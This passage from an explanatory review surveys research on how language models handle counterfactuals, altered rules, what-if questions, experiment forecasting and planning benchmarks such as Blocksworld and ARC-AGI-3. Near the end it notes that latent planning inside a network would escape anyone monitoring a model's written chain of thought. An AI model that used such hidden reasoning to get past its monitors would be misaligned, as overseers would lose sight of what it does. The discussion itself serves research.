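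The last two models in the table are reasoning models, and false conclusions barely affected their accuracy. The distilled DeepSeek model judged 98.1% of the syllogisms correctly, counting both valid and invalid ones, so it was not simply calling every argument valid. Both reasoning models still had a gap of about 15 points on FOLIO, a collection of longer problems, though FOLIO is one of the sets labeled by language models.

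### Familiar tasks with altered rules

A question can also go against a model's habits without containing a false premise. In base 9, which has no digit 9, 35 + 46 is 82 rather than 81. Base 9 is a valid number system, but people rarely use it.

*Reasoning or Reciting?*, the 2023 study in which models did worse on altered tasks, used this example and ten others, including a version of the programming language Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. The researchers tested four models, including GPT-4, and in some arithmetic tests accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. To check whether the models understood the new rule, they asked easier questions, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 usually got these right, so misunderstanding the rule doesn't explain most of its errors.

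The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer. This suggests practice mattered more than similarity to base 10. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap with base 10 but left it large in every base except 8. Models that did better on the normal tasks also tended to do better on the altered ones, so they had learned something that carried over.

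Later models can do much more of this, though not reliably. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave eight open reasoning models arithmetic problems in bases 7 and 10, with numbers of up to ten digits and 32 attempts at each problem. Every model solved every base-10 addition problem at least once. On average, the models left 40% of base-7 multiplication problems unsolved, the highest share for any combination of base and operation. Long multiplication is hard in any base, so the unfamiliar base explains only part of these failures.

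The first attempt could greatly understate a model's ability. A DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights solved 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 on its first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts. All eight models date from 2025, so the best current systems would probably score much higher.

How developers train a model also affects whether it follows a new rule. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, altered mathematics problems so that addition came before multiplication, which makes 2 + 3 × 4 equal 20 instead of 14. When the training reward depended only on the final answer, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights scored 79% on normal problems and 44% on altered ones. When the reward also covered the individual steps, it scored 81% and 73%. The models trained only on final answers often restated the new rule correctly but then calculated in the normal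 order. Restating a premise is therefore poor evidence that a model will follow it. According to *The Illusion of What If*, long answers about the real world can also drift from their premise while still sounding plausible.

Context can also interfere with a new rule. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, another 2026 paper, researchers told models that one word now meant another. Seeing the word used in its ordinary sense, which the models already knew, had little effect on whether they followed the instruction, but seeing it used in a way that suggested a third meaning could override the instruction.

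### Do people have the same trouble?

People also find it hard to judge an argument separately from its conclusion. Many accept the invalid argument "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" because its conclusion is true. Psychologists call this belief bias and have studied it since at least the 1980s. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, a 2025 paper, reviews evidence that language models show similar effects in syllogisms and several other kinds of reasoning.

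Defenders of language models can reasonably reply that nobody takes belief bias as proof that people can't reason, so we shouldn't draw that conclusion about models either. This is a good answer to anyone who treats a drop in accuracy as proof that a model only recites, but it doesn't show that models and people make these mistakes for the same reasons or equally often. Work by Kim and colleagues (2025), summarized in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), provides some evidence about the cause. They examined the internals of language models and found reasoning mechanisms that do not depend on the content but are entangled with the models' world knowledge.

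The similarity may also be only partial. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found belief bias in most of the models it tested. Overall, though, the models were better at judging logical form than the plausibility of a conclusion, which the paper describes as the opposite of the human tendency.

A fair comparison would give people and models the same problems and instructions, and would include invalid arguments, so that accepting everything isn't mistaken for good logic. It would also include versions with nonsense words. Joishy and colleagues tried these on models and found that accuracy was between the scores for true and false conclusions, so knowledge helped with some problems and hurt with others. Researchers would also need to ask participants what they believed, since people may not share the beliefs a test assumes.

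*Reasoning or Reciting?* suggests that people might do badly in base 9 when rushed but could manage with enough time to work and revise, though the study didn't test any people. To find out, researchers would have to vary how long people can think and how much reasoning a model can write, then see whether the gap between normal and altered tasks closes for both. The riddle study described earlier gave people and models the same questions, but it didn't let the models reason at length.

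## Open-ended what-if questions about the real world

A good answer to "What if smartphones had never caught on?" might describe slower growth of the mobile internet, or the devices people would have carried instead. Both answers could be right, and nobody can rerun the past twenty years to check. Researchers have dealt with this either by grading the explanation instead of the conclusion, or by asking only about changes that somebody has made and measured.

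### Grading the explanation

*The Illusion of What If* presents WhatIfBench, a test that grades explanations. The researchers collected 611 questions from sources such as Quora, an alternate-history forum and the xkcd series *What If*. They kept 220, rejecting questions that had no clear premise or that a reader could answer by looking up a fact. Of those kept, 113 are about science and technology, 79 are about history and society, and 28 combine the two.

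Models answer in ordinary prose, and GPT-5.4 marks each answer in two ways. For the process score, it splits the answer into separate claims and links those that the answer connects, forming a graph of causes and effects. It then judges whether the text of the answer explicitly supports each causal link. The process score is the percentage of links that pass.

The rubric score uses a list of requirements written for each question, such as explaining the main mechanisms and admitting uncertainty. GPT-5.4 scores the answer from 1 to 10 on each requirement, and the average of these is converted to a score out of 100. The final score is the average of the process and rubric scores.

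One question was what would have happened if the United States had used female combat pilots in the Second World War. A model answered that the military benefit would have been modest and the social effects much larger. It noted that women were already ferrying aircraft and training male pilots, and that industrial production and logistics mattered more to the outcome of the war. GPT-5.4 scored the answer 3, 5, 6, 6 and 5 on the five requirements, for a rubric score of 50.

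The model got the 3 because it didn't say what earlier change in American society would have led the military to accept women. That matters to writers of alternate history, but the question didn't ask for it, and the model's instructions were just to answer "carefully and directly". In Pearl's scheme, an intervention sets one variable without specifying how it came to have that value, so a reader could reasonably take the question to be only about what would have followed.

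### How six models scored

The last two columns of the table cover only answers with a final score below 60, and one answer could have several faults.

| Model | Process | Rubric | Final | Weak answers with unsupported links | Weak answers that drift from the premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 54.07 | 49.92 | 51.99 | 66.5% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.07 | 46.45 | 52.26 | 59.9% | 38.8% |
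| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.78 | 54.50 | 55.12 | 70.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.43 | 52.24 | 56.33 | 61.9% | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.39 | 54.82 | 59.11 | 60.6% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.94 | 63.31 | 64.62 | 49.3% | 14.5% |

Unsupported causal links were the most common fault for every model. The method is partly responsible, because a low share of supported links is one criterion for calling an answer weak. The researchers also used the same scores and the judge's comments to decide which faults an answer had.

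The figures for premise drift are more informative. An answer drifts if, for example, it assumes that smartphones never spread and later describes people ordering taxis on an app. Models have a similar difficulty with short questions whose premises contradict stored facts, but a long answer gives them many more chances to revert to those facts. GPT-5.5 drifted much less than the other models, at least among its weak answers.

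All six models did better on questions about science and technology than on those about history and society. GPT-5.5's process scores were 72.77 and 57.38, respectively. The researchers suggest this is because scientific mechanisms are more stable, whereas historical questions involve many people and institutions reacting to one another.

### Can we trust the scores?

The process score measures whether an answer states its causal links clearly, not whether they are true. For example, an answer could pass with the claim that a world without smartphones would have more earthquakes because phone signals calm the ground, since that link is explicit. A true link that the reader has to fill in would fail, because GPT-5.4 is instructed to "default to no" and not to use outside knowledge. The rubric score does penalize factual errors, so the earthquake answer would lose marks there.

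This strictness is probably a large part of why the process scores are low. When three people checked a sample of the graphs, they judged 93% to 95% of the causal relations valid. GPT-5.4 accepted only 54% to 66% of the causal links in the models' answers. The two checks used different standards, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that many of the rejected links were sensible but implicit.

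The judge, GPT-5.4, is from the same family as the top-ranked model, GPT-5.5, but simple favouritism doesn't explain the result. When the researchers repeated the marking with Claude Sonnet 5, the ranking stayed the same and final scores moved by 0.63 points on average. Claude Sonnet 5 gave GPT-5.5 a slightly higher score than GPT-5.4 had, and gave Claude Opus 4.7 a slightly lower one. The two judges could still share a preference for a certain kind of answer.

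Answer length also made little difference. GPT-5.5 scored 65.21 when asked for long answers and 65.58 when asked for short ones. Answers that only restated the question scored 6.04, mostly because the rubric's minimum is 1 out of 10.

The automatic final scores from GPT-5.4 also agreed fairly well with human ones. Their correlation was 0.83, compared with 0.94 between two human scorers. People applying these criteria would therefore reach similar results, but this doesn't show that the criteria are the right ones.

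GPT-5.5 is well ahead of four small models, the largest with about 20 billion weights, which scored between 40.80 and 44.36. But the test has no human score for comparison, because no historians or engineers answered the same questions. GPT-5.4 graded under instructions to choose the lower mark when in doubt and to cap the average at 7 out of 10 if an answer missed one major requirement. A careful expert might score 60 or 90 under these rules.

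The researchers also tested the same six models on CounterBench, which uses chains of made-up events. The models scored between 76.7% and 85.7%, whereas most of the older models in the original CounterBench study scored near chance when given only the question. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came first on CounterBench but fourth on WhatIfBench, so following a stated chain of causes and explaining an unstated one seem to be partly separate skills. CoIn, the written procedure that greatly helped several of those older models, raised GPT-5.5's WhatIfBench score by only 1.35 points. It describes how to work through causal links, but in an open question the model has to identify the links first.

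The ranking of models on WhatIfBench closely matched their ranking on a general index of model ability, with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.37 for CounterBench. These figures are rough because they come from only six models. The match may mean that open-ended counterfactuals draw on all of a model's abilities. It may also mean that the judge rewards the thorough writing that stronger models produce on any subject.

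### Policies with measured effects

Economists have measured the effects of some real policies, so answers to what-if questions about those policies can be checked. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He (2026) chose 40 well-known findings and asked four models what would have happened without the policy. Some findings are obvious, and others are ambiguous or counter-intuitive. In one counter-intuitive case, more parents collected their children late after Israeli daycare centres began fining them for it. The usual explanation is that the fine turned an obligation into a service that parents could pay for.

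Each model answered every question ten times with each of five prompts, for a total of 8,000 answers. For 14 of the policies, the models had to answer yes or no to a statement, and they were right 98.7% of the time. But the correct answer was "no" for all 14, so a model that always answered no would have had a perfect score.

The other 26 questions offered a choice of "increase", "decrease" and "no significant change". Average accuracy was 69.3%, with 68.2% for obvious findings, 72.9% for ambiguous ones and 69% for counter-intuitive ones, so surprising results were no harder overall. Asking for step-by-step reasoning instead of a bare answer added 26.7 percentage points on the obvious findings but 13.8 on the counter-intuitive ones, where accuracy rose from 70% to 83.8%. Yanjie He concludes that reasoning only partly overcomes a model's first intuition.

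The low accuracy on obvious findings suggests that models may also have failed to reverse effects they had learned. For example, leading models have very likely learned that smaller classes tend to raise test scores. But the question was what would have happened to the scores *without* smaller classes, so the right answer was "decrease". A model that had learned the effect but didn't reverse it would answer "increase". When the right answer was "increase", 72% of the wrong answers were "decrease". Failing to reverse the effect would explain this pattern, although having learned the wrong effects of the policies could also produce it.

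The wording may have caused other errors. Without the fines, parents would have kept arriving late as often as before, so someone who thought the question was about change over time could defend "no significant change". Writing out the steps would help with both problems, because the model would state what the policy did before working out what would have happened without it.

A misleading hint lowered accuracy more than a counter-intuitive finding did. Accuracy on the 26 questions fell from 72% with a plain question to 34.2% when the prompt mentioned analysts who thought the policy had made no difference. Across all five prompts, GPT-5.2 got 94.3% of these questions right and GPT-4.1 got 51.7%.

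Three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine got 63% to 65% of all 40 cases right, while the models averaged 79.6%. The comparison favours the models, because the study deliberately used findings famous enough to be in their training data. Accuracy had no clear relationship with a finding's citation count, which Yanjie He takes as evidence that the models were not just recalling answers. But when every finding is famous, citation counts may be a poor guide to which ones a model remembers.

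### Experiments the models could not have read about

In much of the research on prediction, the model may remember the results rather than predict them. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) predicted the outcomes of 276 experiments with 78% accuracy, but the experiments came from well-known economics papers that the model may have seen. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues) used GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

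The strongest evidence comes from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026), which used papers that appeared only after the models' training data ended. Economists often register a detailed plan before they run a trial. Vivalt gave models these plans without any results, asked them to predict the size of each effect, and compared the predictions with the papers' reported effects. The sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data ended latest, answered the 862 questions from papers released in May 2026 or later.

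Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations. For comparison, an improvement of 0.1 standard deviations would move an average student from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. Many of the real effects were also small, so the model's error is better judged against that of a simple guess. Guessing the average effect found in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082. GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error, which penalizes large misses heavily, was 39% lower than this guess and 47% lower than always predicting no effect.

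Some of the remaining error comes from the trials. A trial's result differs from the true effect by chance, and its standard error (SE) says by roughly how much. Vivalt therefore also calculated an adjusted error:

adjusted error = average of [(forecast − reported effect)² − SE²]

For trials with a known standard error, this gave 0.0145 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.0323 for the average of the other papers, so the model's error was 55% lower.

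Results could still have leaked into training, so Vivalt searched for earlier talks, abstracts and news reports that revealed a finding. The models had no web access and had to say if they remembered a result. They reported remembering results for some papers that Vivalt had already excluded, but for none in the sample. Even after Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those the model had forecast best, the models still beat the average of the remaining papers.

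The study shows that models can predict the effects of many new interventions from a good description. Economists did not forecast the same trials, so the study doesn't show that models are better at this than economists. It also covers only well-documented trials whose results matched a question closely enough to compare.

### Matching outcomes without predicting effects

A model can predict how many people will do something without being able to predict what would change their behaviour. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, tested for this problem using two COVID-19 vaccination trials, one in rural Ghana and one in Sweden. They asked models for the probability that each participant would get vaccinated, then compared the predictions for people who received an incentive with those for people who did not.

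In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised the vaccination rate by 4.7 percentage points among participants the researchers had set aside for testing. Four open models trained on related trials and surveys estimated the effect at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. GPT-4o estimated 4.2 points without extra training, but its training data may have included the published result.

The researchers then trained the open models on a fifth of the participants. The models predicted vaccination rates accurately, but not the effect of the payment. By chance, the payment appeared to add only 1.6 points among the participants in the training sample, and models trained on that sample alone estimated between 1.6 and 2.8. They had learned the association in their data, including its random errors. The trials were too noisy for Batistoni and colleagues to tell whether these forecasts were more or less accurate than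 predicting no effect. The results are a good reason not to treat accurate outcome rates as evidence of causal knowledge, but we can infer little from them about the much stronger models in Vivalt's study.

Results in the natural sciences are less encouraging. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to predict the results of 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. The models got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts about 20%. The experts were much better than the models at recognizing which questions they could answer. Their accuracy was about 5% when they thought a result was impossible to predict without doing the experiment, and about 80% when they thought it was very predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated the result.

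Vivalt's models seem to have been better calibrated than those in *SciPredict*. They gave ranges that should have contained the reported effect 80% of the time, and for five of the six models, the ranges did so between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time. This may be because most of these models were newer, because the subjects differed, or because asking for a range works better than asking for a rating from 1 to 5.

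Extra training can help with a narrow kind of prediction. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to predict which of two AI research ideas would work better, and let it search for related papers. On ideas about language processing that appeared after the original model's training data ended, it chose correctly 64.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Human experts did much worse.

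### From one effect to a different world

A trial usually measures what one change does to a group of people over months or a few years. An open-ended question, such as what the world would be like without smartphones, requires a model to connect many such effects, each of which alters the conditions for the next. If an answer has a chain of five links, each with an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that the whole chain is right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A model could therefore be good at predicting the effects of single policies and still usually be wrong about where a long chain of consequences ends.

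WhatIfBench can't detect this, because an answer can explain all five links clearly and still be wrong about the world. Trial results can show that a prediction is wrong, but a correct prediction doesn't show that the model understood why the intervention worked. Researchers could combine the two methods by asking for an explanation with each forecast and choosing trials that measure the steps between the intervention and the outcome. In a trial of free tutoring, for example, a model might predict that students would study for longer and that their marks would rise as a result. If marks rose but study time didn't, the model's explanation would be wrong even though it predicted the rise in marks.

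## Planning tasks checked by a program

A field trial tests whether a model can predict the effect of one change. Planning requires a series of such predictions, because each step has to work in the situation the earlier steps would create. A program can check some kinds of plans exactly, which gives a much clearer result than grading an essay about a hypothetical, such as a world without smartphones.

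### A puzzle with three blocks

A planning task consists of a starting state, a set of actions and a goal. Each action has conditions that must hold before it can be taken, and effects on the state. In a family of tasks called Blocksworld, each action moves one block onto another block or onto the table. Nothing can be on top of the block being moved or the block it is moved onto. For example, a task might start with block C on block A, and with A and B on the table. The goal might be a tower with A on B and B on C.

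A can't move yet because C is on it, which leaves three possible first moves:

| First move | State it would produce | Moves still needed |
|---|---|---|
| B onto C | B on C, and C on A | 4 |
| C onto B | C on B, and A on the table | 3 |
| C onto the table | All three blocks on the table | 2 |

Moving B onto C would achieve part of the goal, but it would leave A at the bottom of the tower, and we would have to take the tower apart to free A. We can find this out before moving any blocks by predicting the state after the move and working out what we could do from there.

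The best first move, C onto the table, achieves no part of the goal. Next, we could move A onto B, which is part of the goal, but then B couldn't move onto C because A would be on top of it. If we move B onto C instead, A stays free and can move onto B last.

A checking program goes through a plan one action at a time, beginning from the starting state. It checks that each action's conditions hold, then applies the action's effects. After the last action, it compares the state with the goal. Suppose block C starts on block A, and the plan is "move B onto C, then move A onto B". The program would accept the first move and reject the second, because C is still on A. The plan sounds sensible in English, so a person skimming it could easily miss the mistake.

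Checking a plan still takes little computation as tasks grow, but finding one can become much harder. Three blocks can stand in 13 arrangements, and ten blocks in almost 59 million. Classical planners, which are programs written for such tasks, search the possible states using rules of thumb to estimate which are closer to the goal.

### The case that language models can't plan

In 2022, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues published *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*. The following year they released PlanBench, a collection of planning tasks for testing language models. Kambhampati argued that the models retrieve plans approximately instead of working them out. On his view, they produce text that resembles plans in their training data, and nothing in that process checks whether each action is possible. He still thought models could be useful for suggesting plans,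 as long as another program checked the plans.

Researchers can test this argument by replacing words such as "block" and "table" with meaningless ones while leaving the conditions and effects unchanged. A classical planner treats the two versions as the same task, but a model that depends on having read about stacking blocks can no longer use that knowledge. Early language models failed almost completely on these scrambled tasks, as Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) recount in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*.

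This was good evidence that the models relied on familiar wording, but weaker evidence that they could only retrieve plans, because meaningful names also help someone who is reasoning. Most people would find the three-block puzzle much harder if they were told that they may "gup" a "zill" only when no other zill "morps" it. A model that can reason might fail scrambled tasks for the same reason, so success on them is more informative than failure.

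Reasoning models did better, though at first it was unclear why. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) tested nine models on 93 tasks from five families, including Blocksworld and a robot bartender. The best two, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode, each solved 63.4%. A classical planner solved 91 of the 93. The tasks came from competitions held between 2000 and 2014, so solutions may well have been in the training data. Even models without a reasoning mode did well on the elevator tasks, which Goebel and Zips thought might be a sign of this.

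### New tasks from old families

Corrêa and colleagues reduced this risk by generating 360 new tasks, 45 from each of eight families in the 2023 International Planning Competition. The new tasks were also much larger. Blocksworld tasks in PlanBench have at most 5 blocks and need at most 16 steps, whereas the new ones have up to 477 blocks, and some plans exceed 1,000 steps.

Each model got one attempt at each task and could not use tools, so it could not run a search program or test part of a plan. The prompt contained the formal description of the task, two example tasks from other families with their plans, and a checklist of common mistakes. A standard program called VAL then checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers ran three classical planners with a limit of 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

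The strongest classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 of the 360 tasks. In the updated version of the study, which includes models from 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and GPT-5 solved 205. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, solved none, and GPT-4.1 solved 20. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 45 in each family, and the "scrambled" columns give the models' results on scrambled versions.

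| Family | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, scrambled | GPT-5 | GPT-5, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches to children, some with allergies) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
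| Sokoban (pushing boxes to targets) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| All 360 tasks | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Gemini's lead of 11 tasks is small. With a single attempt per task, luck can affect the result. The Transport results suggest that it did, since Gemini solved four more of those tasks with meaningless names than with real ones. The total also depends on the choice of task families. Gemini was well ahead in Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same pattern of actions, but solved only about half as many Rovers tasks as the classical planner. Still, these results clearly contradict the older claim that language models could not plan reliably even on very small tasks.

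### Could the model have recognized the tasks?

Gemini solved only 14 fewer tasks when the names were scrambled, while GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer. GPT-4.1 solved none of the scrambled tasks. Gemini also wrote much longer chains of thought for the scrambled tasks.

Memory could also have helped if a model recognized a scrambled task from its structure, as a chess player would recognize chess with renamed pieces. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's reasoning to check for this. Gemini regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never the other four.

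Gemini's total fell by seven tasks in each group, from 104 to 97 in the families it recognized and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition explained the high scores, Gemini should have lost far more in the families it didn't recognize. Recognition is therefore an unlikely explanation for most of its success, though this check is not conclusive, because a model may recognize a task without writing that down.

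A defender of the retrieval view could instead make the weaker claim that models remember general methods rather than particular plans. Some evidence supports this. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from the bottom up. This method works for any number of blocks and avoids the kind of choice that made the three-block puzzle tricky. Over hundreds of moves, the model must still keep track of where every block is, but it hardly has to compare alternatives.

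Sokoban is a better test of looking ahead. Boxes can be pushed but not pulled, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless move can make the task impossible. Gemini solved 15 of these tasks, compared with 22 for the planner Scorpion Maidu. Robots in Floortile can also trap themselves, behind tiles they have painted. Gemini did slightly better than the planner on Floortile, although its score fell from 25 to 18 when the names were scrambled. The models can handle some tasks in which mistakes are permanent, but they are stronger on other tasks.

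### What a classical planner still does better

A classical planner produces only valid plans, and with enough time and memory it will find a plan if one exists. A language model can produce invalid plans, and its failure to find a plan doesn't show that none exists. Goebel and Zips found that o1 sometimes declared a task unsolvable, even though the classical planner solved nearly all of them. Checking the output with VAL filters out invalid plans but doesn't solve the tasks the model fails on.

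The tests also accepted any valid plan, however long. Finding the shortest plan is harder, and Corrêa and colleagues say classical planners still have a decisive advantage there. The study left out tasks involving time or numerical quantities.

The classical planners run on a single processor core and typically finish within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 of the tasks, needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialized chips. For someone who already has a formal description of a task, a language model is usually an inefficient way to solve it. The results are therefore useful mainly as evidence of what the models can do.

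### One ability or two?

Producing a plan combines several skills, and a score for the whole plan doesn't show which of them a model lacks. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for separate abilities in the results of ACPBench-Hard, a test with 130 questions of each of eight kinds, 1,040 in all, marked by a program. The study covered 11 open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, the largest with 27 billion weights. The models answered directly or with a chain of thought, and most were also tested as agents that could keep notes in files.

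The researchers borrowed a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, each model has one ability, θ, each question has a difficulty, b, and the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between them. They compared this with versions that have several abilities. The version they preferred has two, and multiplies the chances of success on each:

P(right answer) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

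Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. If a model has a 90% chance of managing the first part of a question and a 20% chance of managing the second, it has an 18% chance of getting the question right. Improving only the first ability cannot raise that chance above 20%.

This version fitted the results best after the researchers penalized more complicated versions, but the improvement was modest. It correctly predicted 86.1% of the results held back for checking, compared with 84.7% for the version with a single ability.

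Huang and colleagues call the first ability operational reasoning. It covers questions about which actions are possible now, what an action would change, and where a faulty plan first goes wrong. In the three-block puzzle, one such question is what is on top of A after B moves onto C. The second ability, which they call structural enumeration, involves surveying the states that could ever come about. It covers whether something can ever become true, whether an action can ever become possible, and what every successful plan must achieve along the way. In the block puzzle, every successful plan must at some point leave A with nothing on top of it.

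Operational reasoning improved greatly with model size and with a chain of thought, while structural enumeration barely changed with size and didn't improve with a chain of thought. The hardest questions asked for an action that could never become possible. Models got about 3% of these right when they had to name the action themselves, and 69% when they had a chain of thought and four options. Choosing is easier partly because guessing alone would get 25%, and partly because the model no longer has to find candidate actions.

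The researchers also gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete, correct list of reachable states. Its accuracy on questions about what could become true rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. When it had to write a program to produce the list, accuracy fell to 35.4%, mostly because its programs described the task incorrectly or missed states. This supports the idea that producing the list is the difficult part. But the complete list raised accuracy on questions about impossible actions only from 6.9% to 10.0%, and it didn't help with questions about what every plan must achieve. The second "ability" may therefore be a mixture of several things.

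The study included no leading commercial models, so it doesn't show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro has the same weakness. Either way, the two sets of results are compatible. To find one plan for delivering a package, a model needs to predict the effects of its actions and have a good idea of which to try. Showing that the package can't be delivered requires ruling out every possible plan. A model can score in Corrêa and colleagues' test only by producing a plan, so the test provides no evidence about whether models can show that a task is impossible.

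### Games without instructions

All these tasks come with a full statement of the rules, but ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games released in March 2026, does not. According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions at each turn. The player isn't told what the colours represent, what the actions do or how to win, so it has to try actions, work out the rules from what happens, and then plan with them.

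The ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the number a typical person needs on a first attempt. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, set this human standard by testing about 500 members of the public, as it explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. To score 100%, a model must finish every level in no more actions than the standard for that level. A model that tries actions at random until something works therefore scores very low.

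Every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, which later led the WhatIfBench ranking. Scores then rose quickly. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the newest models' scores on two set-ups.

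| Model | Date | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March 2026 | 0.51% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had given a slightly lower figure, 79%, for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard set-up in November. The model's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the set-up, but the other recent scores there match those from the adapted set-up.

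In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's earlier reasoning from turn to turn and condenses long histories. This raised GPT-6 Astra's best score by 37 points with no change to its weights. A good part of the model's apparent failure to understand the games therefore came from losing what it had already worked out.

Software around the model can make an even larger difference. Zeng and colleagues had models write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and plan by running it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this method and 13.33% without it. Developers can study the public games in advance, so these scores are not directly comparable with those in the table, which come from games that ARC Prize keeps private.

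GPT-6 Astra developed something similar by itself. ARC Prize reports that the model kept notes in its own compact code, recording where objects were, how they interacted, and the actions it planned to take, in order. On the adapted set-up, it needed fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. A player who understands a game needs few actions because they can test most ideas in their head. The low action counts are therefore good evidence that the model was predicting the results of its moves.

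ARC Prize points out that the games are a narrow test. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every game has a definite goal. Someone planning to open a restaurant faces much less predictable conditions.

### What a good plan shows

These results are strong evidence that the best models can work out, many times in a row, what would follow from an action nobody has taken. In Pearl's terms, these are predictions about interventions rather than counterfactuals. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to counterfactuals because a player has to infer hidden rules from what happened, but the player then uses those rules to decide what to do next.

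The evidence also comes from models that write out their reasoning, so it doesn't settle whether a network plans ahead without writing anything down. A plan may fail because the model put in too little effort, and researchers have used Blocksworld to measure this.

A valid plan is much weaker evidence of intention. Scorpion Maidu solves these tasks about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro, and hardly anyone would say that it intends to build a tower of blocks. Treating Gemini's plans as a sign of intention therefore requires a reason that doesn't apply equally to Scorpion Maidu. Gemini's task also ends once it has written a plan, so it never has to choose between following it and doing something else.

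In ARC-AGI-3, a model carries out its plans and changes them when a game behaves unexpectedly. GPT-6 Astra's notes included unfinished plans, which sounds more like Anna arranging her trip and looking for a bus when the train is cancelled. But a model could play just as well by working out the best move afresh on every turn, without being committed to any earlier decision. Preserving earlier reasoning helps a lot, but that reasoning contains the rules of the game as well as the model's plans, so the benefit doesn't show that the model is committed to those plans. Researchers could separate the two by deleting only the plans and seeing whether the model's play changes.

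## Signs of planning inside the network

A person writing a rhyming couplet may think of the second rhyme first and then look for a line that leads to it. A language model could do something similar inside the network without writing the plan out, which is called latent planning. Anyone who monitors a model by reading its chain of thought would miss it.

Researchers have looked for latent planning in small cases, such as how a model chooses a rhyme or picks between "a" and "an". Their results seem to contradict each other, largely because they disagree about what should count as a plan.

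### Information about later words is not yet a plan

For every token, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, which are the network's internal activity. Qwen3-32B, for example, has 64 layers and produces 5,120 numbers per token at each layer. When the network processes a later token, it can use the activity from earlier ones.

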